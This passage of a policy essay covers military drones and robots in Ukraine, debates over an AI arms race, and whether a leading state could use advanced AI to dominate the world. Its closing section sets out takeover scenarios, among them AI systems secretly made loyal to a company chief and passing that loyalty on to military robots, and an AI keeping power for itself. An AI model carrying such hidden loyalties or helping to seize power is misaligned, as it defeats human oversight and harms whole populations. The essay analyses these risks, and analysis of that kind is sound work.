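Finally, armies use cheap machines in place of soldiers they lack or do not want to lose. Russian drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for trucks, so Ukraine uses small ground robots to deliver supplies and bring back the wounded. The robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). That is growth of about 17 percent a month. The vast majority of missions were supply runs. Units earn points for each mission they log, which they can spend on equipment, so they have a reason to over-report. But the ministry's orders have grown too. By late August it had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots, almost twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000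 missions using ground drones* (2026).

Armed ground robots have had mixed results. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only unmanned machines for the first time in the war, and that the Russians there had surrendered (Newsit, *Ουκρανία*, 2026). In the autumn, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian lines. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated them.

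A shortage of soldiers leads armies to use robots, but not necessarily autonomous ones. A remotely controlled supply robot, for example, still needs a driver. Autonomy becomes attractive when drivers also run short or the enemy jams their signals. Even then, armies have mostly kept a person in the decision to attack. In Ukraine's Kolibri drones, software finds a target and draws a rectangle around it, a pilot confirms the attack, and the drone then homes in without a link, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. Because the pilot has to confirm the attack, the Kolibri is not an autonomous weapon. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary even in the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and endanger its own side or civilians.

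### Fielded, tested and displayed

News about military AI often mixes weapons that troops use with prototypes and parade exhibits. The table separates them as of late 2026.

| State | Fielded | Tested or entering production | Displayed, or reported by foreign officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Automatic air defence; Maven targeting software | Fury uncrewed combat aircraft; swarm flights in exercises | |
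| China | Remotely piloted armed drones | Formation flight of 67 drones (2016) | Uncrewed combat aircraft (2025 parade); swarms that attack without human input |
| Russia | Attack drones with onboard target recognition; ground robots | Armed ground vehicle in Syria (2018), which failed | Lancet drones that circle and pick their own targets |
| Ukraine | More than 70 AI targeting systems; self-homing interceptors; ground robots | Hands-off strikes on moving vehicles; headquarters software | |

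Ukraine has the longest list of fielded weapons, because it is fighting for survival and publishes much of what it does. UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets* reports that the defence ministry aims to equip every drone at the front with such technology. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that drones of all kinds account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Ukraine has good reason to publicise its successes, and its figures do not always agree. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) covers only January to mid-September. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the claim for the year had passed 4,000 by late November, while the General Staff's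 separate count since 2022 stood at 3,213. The count covering more years should be higher, so the two must be counting different things.

Evidence about Russia often comes from wreckage. In June 2025, Ukrainians examined an Iranian-designed Shahed drone with a thermal camera and a small Nvidia computer. *New Shahed drone with AI thermal targeting discovered in Ukraine* (Cherevko, 2025) describes it as able to identify targets autonomously. Wreckage can hardly prove that the computer chose the target, and a person may have been involved, because the model the drone resembled also works with a control station and a radio relay. Russia's Lancet drones carry the same kind of computer to recognise targets in the last phase of flight. Only American officials have described a version that circles and selects targets by itself.

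Most of the exaggeration about military robots concerns swarms. In a true swarm, the drones coordinate with each other as events unfold, but a large formation can look the same when every drone is following a preprogrammed route. A Chinese supplier flew 67 drones together at an air show in 2016, but showed an attack on a missile launcher only in an accompanying animated film, according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026). Kempkey and colleagues find that no army has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a more modest use by Ukrainian units, which flew groups of about three drones with software from the company Swarmer that let the drones decide among themselves when to strike.

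Targeting software is much more widely used, though Horowitz and Kahn stress that it is not a weapon. It recommends targets, people decide whether to attack them, and the weapon they use may have no autonomy. The American version, Maven, began in 2017 because the military was collecting more video and satellite imagery than anyone could make sense of. Google helped at first but withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, took over in 2019. US Central Command used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Ukraine is testing a system for headquarters that also tries to predict Russian manoeuvres, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*.

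Only the United States publishes a budget that allows much comparison. In *US, China race to build AI weapons*, a New York Times report from April 2026, Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian put the Pentagon's latest request for autonomous systems at more than $13 billion. They add that total spending on AI is hard to trace because it is spread over many programmes. Some researchers think China spends a comparable amount, but the Chinese government gives no figure. The machines can be cheap. In the first months of 2026, Ukraine's front-line units received more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and jamming devices through an online marketplace for about $330 million, or roughly $1,800 each.

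### Other people's wars as testing grounds

Countries that are not fighting in Ukraine learn from those that are. Kempkey and colleagues describe a group of states that trade lessons from the front. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Shahed drones. Russia uses Iranian designs in Ukraine, and what it learns improves the weapons that Iran later passes to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

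Up to 12 British arms companies may also train AI on five million frames of Ukrainian combat if the data stays inside a protected Ukrainian system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). Such data is valuable because a company cannot easily stage it. A program trained only on images of tanks on a sunny proving ground may fail to recognise a burnt, muddy tank under a net.

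The war in Ukraine has cut development times from years to months, according to Kempkey and colleagues. They are unsure whether this makes a war between great powers more likely, partly because the fighting seems to favour defenders, as cheap drones have made massed attacks with armour extremely expensive. The lessons of Ukraine may also not apply elsewhere. A small drone that can destroy a tank ten kilometres away could not cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. For a war there, the United States and China need aircraft with far greater range, and their rivalry in robots is easiest to observe in those aircraft.

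### A parade in Beijing and a factory in Ohio

On 3 September 2025, Xi Jinping watched a military parade with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. Trucks carried several models of drone built to fly into battle alongside fighter jets with little or no steering from the ground. Three American defence and intelligence officials told Frenkel and colleagues that the Pentagon concluded its own programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's. Officials then pressed American companies to move faster. In March 2026, the defence start-up Anduril began making a similar aircraft, the Fury, at a new factory outside Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap.

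The parade can explain only part of what looks like a textbook case of action and reaction. The US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build such aircraft in April 2024, and Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. General Atomics' prototype first flew a week before the parade. So China's display did not cause the American programme. At most, it brought production forward by three months, and some of that may simply reflect a company doing well on its first big order.

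The Pentagon's conclusion also deserves some caution. A parade can prove that an aircraft exists, but not how well it flies, how many China has, or whether its software works when someone is jamming it. The officials may have had better evidence from spies and satellites. But they spoke anonymously, and appearing to be behind can help a department that is asking for money. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, who sells AI weapons himself, says that Russia, China and the United States are all building them to deter one another.

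Chinese planners, in turn, may have seen their own programme as the one catching up, having watched the United States award contracts for uncrewed combat aircraft in 2024. Frenkel and colleagues report that agents of all three powers study each other's factories, displays and arms deals. Nobody outside the secret programmes knows who leads, and the security dilemma is most damaging under this kind of uncertainty.

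### What counts as an arms race

Scholars have tried to define an arms race strictly enough to distinguish it from ordinary military modernisation. Samuel Huntington, in *Arms Races* (1958), called it a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He distinguished races in quantity, in which each side builds more weapons such as battleships, from races in quality, in which each side tries to invent a better weapon. He thought races in quantity were more likely to end in war.

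Colin Gray, in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971), set four conditions:

- at least two parties know that they are adversaries;
- each designs its forces with the other's forces in mind;
- they compete in the quantity or quality of their weapons;
- they increase or improve these weapons rapidly.

Later researchers tried to quantify "rapidly". Paul Diehl (1983) counted an arms race when both rivals raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years in a row. A threshold like this is easy to apply to a century of budgets, but it would miss two states that held total spending steady while moving money from tanks to robots.

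For armed robots, the rivalry between the United States and China meets most of these conditions. Both know they are adversaries, and the response to the parade is evidence that the Pentagon plans with Chinese forces in mind. So far they compete mainly in quality. Whether they are moving fast enough is less clear. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of the three years to 2025, just short of Diehl's threshold, though many analysts think the official figure leaves out substantial spending. Neither country publishes reliable yearly figures for robots alone.

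Russia and Ukraine exceed any threshold for growth, but Huntington's definition of an arms race excludes them because they are at war. The exclusion matters because a state that arms against a rival in peacetime is guessing what it might need, while Ukraine is replacing drones it has just used. Its growth of 17 percent a month shows how fast a desperate country can build robots, but is little guide to how fast two wary states would build them in peacetime.

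General-purpose AI fits the definitions of an arms race poorly because a language model is not an armament, even if armed forces can use one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this field tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses, but that it could contain an arms race in military applications. Many prefer the term "technology race". One study that Hatz discusses uses the Space Race as its model, in which prestige was a major motive.

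Calling the competition a technology race rather than an arms race matters less for Tomasik's argument than it may seem. His fourth premise needs rivals who hurry and take risks to be first, and they can do that in a technology race too. The premise does need at least two states to be racing, or one state to believe that another is racing against it.

### Scharre's case against the phrase

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomous weapons policy, made the best-known case against the phrase "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads through everything a military does, from repairing engines to sorting intelligence, so there is no single weapon to count. He also found that spending was far too low for an arms race, in which states raise their spending abnormally fast. One estimate put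 the Pentagon's research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. He thought the competition was closer to an ordinary security dilemma, which could still be dangerous if it led militaries to field systems before they were safe.

Russia invaded Ukraine about seven months after the article appeared, and drones have since gone from a useful extra to the main means of killing on the battlefield. The American government now uses the language of a race. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to adopt AI and "accelerate like hell". Compared with the $5 billion of 2020, the $13 billion request for autonomous systems implies that spending has grown by around 15 percent a year, nearly double Diehl's threshold. But the comparison is rough, because the older figure covers research on all kinds of AI and the newer one includes buying aircraft and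 boats. The request is also still little more than 1 percent of a defence budget of about a trillion dollars. Scharre's argument about spending is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, but it has not been refuted.

Horowitz's point about general-purpose technology has held up better. He compares AI to electricity and notes that nobody talks about an electricity arms race. This is a good reason not to describe AI as a whole as an arms race, but states can still race to build particular weapons that use AI. Steam turbines were also a general-purpose technology, needed in power stations, yet Britain and Germany raced to build turbine-powered battleships before 1914.

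Horowitz and Kahn give another reason to separate the two races. A weapon needs software that does a narrow job reliably on a small onboard computer, and they do not yet see what a large language model would add. Such a model would also be much harder to test. If they are right, a country could win the race for general AI without improving its drones much in the short run, or build excellent drones without being close to superintelligence. Language models are more useful in headquarters, since they are good at summarising reports and drafting plans.

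### Is China racing for superintelligence?

American leaders openly say they want to win the AI race. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 the president declared that whoever wins AI wins. However, the commission's proposal has not become a government programme, and Washington does not always act as if it believed these statements. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

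Some Chinese statements sound similar. Xi said in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition, and the government's 2017 plan is for China to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025, the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, described superintelligence as the goal and AGI as a stage on the way. But wanting to lead an industry is different from wanting to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it. An executive's ambitions, in China or the United States, are also weak evidence of the state's.

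China's actions fit the milder reading better. Its 2025 "AI Plus" policy aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and public offices. Companies such as DeepSeek have published the weights of their best models, the numbers that let anyone run them, which seems an unlikely step for a country seeking a monopoly. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public.

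China's public talk of using AI in hospitals does not show that it isn't racing, because a government racing in secret would say the same. A company that is behind may publish its model's weights to weaken the leader's business, and could stop once it caught up. China is also short of the best chips, so it may be holding back partly because it has to. The evidence therefore establishes only that the American claim of a two-sided race for superintelligence goes well beyond what anyone has shown about China. In a race for AGI, at most one side meets Gray's condition that each side shapes its efforts around the other.

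### Races against rivals who were not ahead

States have raced to build a weapon before because they feared an enemy would get it first. German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists had good reason to fear that Hitler would get a bomb. That fear did much to start the Manhattan Project. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept only a small research effort going. The Allies did not find out until late 1944, when an American intelligence team captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the German threat. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he heard that there was no German bomb to deter. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the weapon on Japan.

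Secrecy about nuclear research turned another country, the Soviet Union, into a real rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Spies then brought Moscow details of the Allied work. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks key ideas about powerful AI would leak at a similar rate even under the security of Los Alamos.

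The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, was a mistake of a different kind, because the Soviet Union encouraged it. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and in 1958 American intelligence thought he could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, it had lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. This gave Khrushchev, now exposed as the weaker side, a strong motive to take risks, and in 1962 he sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference.

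In both cases the build-up continued after better information arrived, because laboratories, companies and armed services had come to depend on it. This is a reason to check a rival's position before starting a large programme, and to distrust a check based only on a parade. States can also underestimate a rival, so these cases do not show that such fears are usually exaggerated. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949.

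## Whether the first state to build advanced AI could take over the world

Tomasik called building AI "the ultimate arms race" because he expected the winner to be able to give everyone else orders. Coming second would then be a disaster, far worse than losing some export sales.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technology and other advantages great enough for their holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder could be a state, a company, a small group or an AI system. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard changes over time, since technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. No government can rule the world, although several could wreck much of it with nuclear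 weapons.

People can easily mistake a smaller advantage for one that would let a state take over the world. Britain had the world's strongest navy in 1900, but this would not have let it conquer Germany. The United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods in 1945, but this did not let it dictate to the Soviet Union. Its monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years.

At least six things have to be true for a state to take over the world by building advanced AI first:

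1. AI speeds up its own improvement.
2. The leader therefore pulls further ahead.
3. Rivals cannot copy or steal the advance in time.
4. Better software becomes physical power.
5. The leader can neutralise nuclear retaliation.
6. The leader uses its advantage.

Small doubts about each step make the whole chain much less likely. If each step is 90 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones succeed, the whole chain has a 53 percent chance. At 80 percent each, the chance falls to 26 percent. But a state might be able to skip a step, for example by persuading rival leaders to surrender.

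### How far a lead could grow

AI companies already rely on AI systems to write code for the next ones, which Rendall and colleagues think is arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI that can do any remote job by about 2027, and vastly superhuman AI about a year later, because the earlier systems would take over AI research.

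Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, estimates how large such a workforce could be. If AI needs no more computation than a human brain by 2030, a leading company could run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. Nobody knows whether AI will be that efficient by then.

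Even 50 billion researchers would have to share the company's computers. They could choose a month-long experiment more wisely, but they could not make it finish sooner. Good ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014) gave a reason to expect that an AI project would not get far ahead of the rest of the world early on. Until a project does most of its own improving, most of its progress comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving about as fast.

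Suppose that AI capability doubles every d months and that one state is L months ahead. The leader's systems are then 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's, so a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
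| 14 months | 11 | 128 | 16,384 |

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gaps between the top American companies are smaller. Forethought notes that, as of April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever led on a particular hard science test. These comparisons cover only released models, and companies use new models internally for months before release, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

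The leader's capability might also start doubling faster before its rival's does. For example, a leader that is four months ahead while capability doubles every four months is twice as capable as its rival. If the leader then reaches the point at which AI does the research, and its capability starts doubling every month, it will double four times in the four months its rival takes to reach the same point. The leader will then be 16 times as capable as its rival.

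If the leader and its rival then both double their capability every month, a four-month lead keeps the leader 16 times as capable. If progress later hits a limit, the rival reaches it four months after the leader and the advantage disappears. Although the leader's margin in capability has grown, its lead is still only four months, and it has to turn its superiority into lasting control within that time. Forethought suggests that a leader could gain more time by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects.

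None of these ratios measures military power. A ratio of 16 could mean a system can complete tasks that are 16 times as long, or that it does the same task with a sixteenth of the computing power. Neither means an army can destroy 16 times as many tanks. Weapons also take time to test and build. If a new drone needs six months of design and 18 months of testing and factory preparation, designing it 16 times as fast shortens the total from 24 months to a little over 18.

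The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about economic size in KatjaGrace's reading group. A project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still have only a modest share of the world's output. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. The leading projects are much bigger now. One that spent $100 billion a year would match the world's military spending, about $2.7 trillion in 2024, if it became 27 times as productive. Christiano thought that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

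### Copying and stealing the advance

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach much the same conclusion about states in *The Manhattan Trap*. If AI improved military capability gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up, or interfere with the leader's project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a decisive military advantage would require a very rapid or sudden leap. They treat this leap as an assumption that people who want to race have to make, not as their own prediction.

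Rivals could also steal the leader's model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Katzke and Futerman call perfect security impossible, because people make mistakes, take bribes and give in to extortion. They add that the strictest precautions might put off talented researchers the project needs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb despite tight military security. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American one.

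Even with that description, the Soviet Union took four years, because it had to find uranium and build a reactor. A state that stole an AI model could use it within days if it had enough chips. If the leader had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many copies. The thief would also have only the version it stole. If capability doubled every month, a two-month-old copy would be a quarter as capable as the latest version, unless the thief stole a newer one. Theft could therefore eliminate most of a lead in software but leave the leader with an advantage in hardware, which is much harder to steal.

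### From software to an army of machines

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". His main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years destroyed about 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost only a few dozen. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, the leading state might have a similar advantage over every other state. But the coalition first spent about five months shipping its forces to the Gulf, and Saddam Hussein remained in power until 2003.

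Some readers in KatjaGrace's group cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire after arriving with a few hundred men. Others replied that smallpox had helped the Spaniards and that many local enemies of the Aztecs and Incas had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote forecasts about AI, answered that an AI trying to take over could find human allies too. A leading state could also arm factions inside other countries, which would take far fewer machines than conquering those countries directly.

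Without such allies, the leader would need a very large number of machines. A million small attack drones, at Ukraine's average of about $1,800 apiece, would cost $1.8 billion and could kill on a huge scale, but they could not search a house or keep a port running. American counterinsurgency doctrine has long used a rule of thumb of about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. For China's 1.4 billion people, that comes to 28 million, about as many as all the world's armed forces have on active duty. If a robot could do the work of five soldiers because it did not sleep or take leave, 5.6 million robots would be enough.

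Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, factories make a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence arrives. At that rate, a state could build 5.6 million in under six months, or 28 million in a little over two years. But getting from 13,000 a year to a million a month takes almost ten doublings. To do that within a seven-month lead, a state would have to double production every three weeks. If production grew as fast as Ukraine's ground-robot missions did in 2026, reaching a million a month would take more than three and a half years.

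Estimates differ mainly because people disagree about how much of that time AI could eliminate. Optimists expect a superintelligent planner to convert car factories and tell human workers exactly what to do, with robots later building more robots. The best precedent for conversion is the Second World War. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, and the plant reached its peak output of about one aircraft an hour in 1944. AI might shorten that considerably, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

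A shortage of raw materials probably wouldn't prevent a first robot army, but access to them might determine who could build it. At about three kilograms of rare-earth magnets per robot, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes, roughly 1 percent of annual world production. China makes about 90 percent of these magnets, and in April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on them were affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot. China also has far more experience of automation. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The country that first built superintelligence might have fewer factories for it to use than its rival.

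Running costs are just as uncertain. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour, including the price of the machine, and that this could fall below $1 once production grows. Without counting losses in combat, a million robots working around the clock would cost about $158 billion a year at the first price and less than $9 billion at the second.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that intelligence would remove these delays. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. People with conflicting interests and different information would still have to agree on factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions before an army had the drones, and thousands more before it could fight with them. Fearon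 therefore thinks AI may give the greatest military advantage to whichever country reorganises its arms industry best. A dictator who could ignore objections might do this faster, but he could lose that advantage if he made an expensive mistake and people were too afraid to report it.

### Nuclear retaliation

A large robot army would not be enough against a country that could destroy the attacker's cities. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, and a tiny economy compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now nobody can safely invade it, and the United States has not even been able to make it give up its weapons programme, despite having far more warheads, tanks and money. Fearon says a nuclear crisis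 is less like a wrestling match than an auction, in which the side that cares more can keep raising the risk.

To end this protection, the leader would have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or stop almost all of those it fired. Missile submarines survive because the sea hides them, and mobile launchers because they move. People who think AI could make this possible first argue that it could combine faint signals from thousands of underwater microphones, satellites and drones, and track every vehicle that might be a launcher. In 1991, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill, but better surveillance has since made such vehicles easier to find, even without superintelligence.

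An attacker would need an extremely high success rate. If a rival keeps its weapons on 100 submarines, trucks and aircraft, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. If missile defences also stop nine in ten of the surviving weapons, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 90 percent, but the attacker still has a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. This calculation assumes that each failure is independent, though a single software fault could ruin the whole attack.

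Fearon's deeper objection is that the attacker could never know these percentages. Success would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire arsenal. The defender could also make the attack harder at fairly low cost:

- It could deploy decoys, or choose its submarines' routes by a physical random process, which no amount of intelligence can predict.
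- It could isolate its launch systems from outside networks and send orders with printed tables of random codes.
- It could use weapons that avoid missile defences altogether. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defence.
- It could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Traffickers already get huge quantities of drugs past border guards.

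Some of these defences are weaker than they look. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no connection to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Fearon replies that disabling a rival's command system would give the attacker only a temporary advantage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the rival repaired the system.

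Time is a bigger problem for his case, since the defender must finish its countermeasures before the leader is ready. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States could hide missile submarines in Lake Superior if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans. But they sit too deep in the water to pass through the locks of the Saint Lawrence Seaway, so the navy would probably have to build them on the lakes. Decoys and stricter isolation would be quicker. A state that started years in advance could be safe, but one that dismissed superintelligence as science fiction might have only a few months to prepare.

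Rendall and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, drawing on Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who compare a superintelligence's powers to a god's. People speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would hold, but not a reason to think any particular method of defeating it would work. Fearon thinks sensible policy becomes impossible if people may imagine any power that the laws of physics allow. He concedes that AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat his countermeasures, but he considers such AI fanciful.

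His argument also doesn't apply to most countries. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and although some others can rely on a nuclear ally, at least if the ally would risk its own cities for them, the rest have no such protection. Fearon accepts that AI could make conventional forces better at taking territory from these countries. A state that led in AI might therefore dominate much of the world without being able to disarm Russia or China. This would fall short of Bostrom's definition, but it would still be serious for the countries involved.

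### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, seven times its average lead in AI. It did not take over the world, although some people thought it should try. Bertrand Russell wanted the West to use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* suggests that the United States could in theory have used its monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947 and "win automatically", and that Americans did not attack because they were not psychopaths.

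An American victory would not have been certain. The United States had 13 bombs in July 1947 and 50 a year later, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but not to make the Soviet government surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently survived a war that killed around 27 million of its people. One of KatjaGrace's readers made the same argument, adding that Stalin had never cared much about casualties.

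The monopoly did not let the United States get its way by threats either. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, and the Americans responded by flying in coal and food. A monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon therefore fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage, though it might have become one if the United States had built hundreds of bombs before the Soviet Union built any.

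The United States had several reasons not to use threats or preventive war to preserve its nuclear monopoly. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* reviews a book on the question by the political scientist George Quester and credits him with examining every hypothesis. One reason was that the monopoly itself reduced the pressure to act. According to *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, it allowed American leaders to avoid hard choices about strategy, and distance already protected them from invasion. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* adds that many decisions depended on how long the monopoly would last. American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb was still years away, so waiting looked fairly safe.

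President Truman chose to keep the American monopoly on the atomic bomb for as long as he could. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* describes how revelations of Soviet spying in 1945 and 1946 made it politically harder for him to argue for international control, since he would have had to trade the weapon for Stalin's promise not to build one. Although distrust of Moscow stopped him from sharing the bomb, it did not lead him to use it to conquer other countries.

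This history counts against the assumption that a leader will use its advantage, but the analogy with AI is imperfect. Unlike atomic bombs, advanced AI might be able to design better versions of itself, run factories and police a conquered city. The only way to exploit the bomb was to kill huge numbers of people or threaten to, whereas Astral Codex Ten imagines superintelligence bringing about a "bloodless regime change". A president who would never order mass killing might be willing to order a bloodless takeover. He might also feel that he had to hurry if America were three months ahead of China, as in Astral Codex Ten's example. America could not then wait for years as Truman did, and China might consider attacking American data centres while it still could.

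In another respect, Truman's position was easier than an AI leader's would be. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons in 1947, while the United States or China would now face eight other nuclear states. *The Foundations of a New World Order* notes that American leaders in the 1940s also had no established ideas about how nuclear weapons could be used, which makes their case unusual even in nuclear history. Leaders today have read decades of forecasts about what superintelligence could do for them, and may be readier to act on those forecasts.

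### Who would rule

If a country gained control of the world, particular people would give the orders. So far, rulers have needed others to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing in May 1989, however, the government arrested him and found other commanders.

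A government with enough armed robots would not need the cooperation of an elite unit such as the Soviet Union's Alpha Group. Forethought argues that a head of state could push for robots that obey him even when his orders break the law, especially in a crisis, when he could claim that checking the robots would lose a war. He would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

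The plotter might also come from a company. If AI systems did most of a developer's research, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to weapons that the armed forces bought in good faith. Auditors might miss it if their own AI was weaker than the company's. Someone with superior hacking tools could instead take over robots that other people had built. Forethought says all of this depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. The plotter would also have to trust the AI with the takeover, which would make it easier for the AI to keep power for itself.

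How many people hold power in a country matters more if that country also leads the world. Forethought warns that whoever seized power in the leading country might eventually control all the others. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* lists the danger that a state, an elite or even one person could gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else. A ruler whose machines obeyed him could then dispense with even his closest allies, and might stay in power indefinitely.

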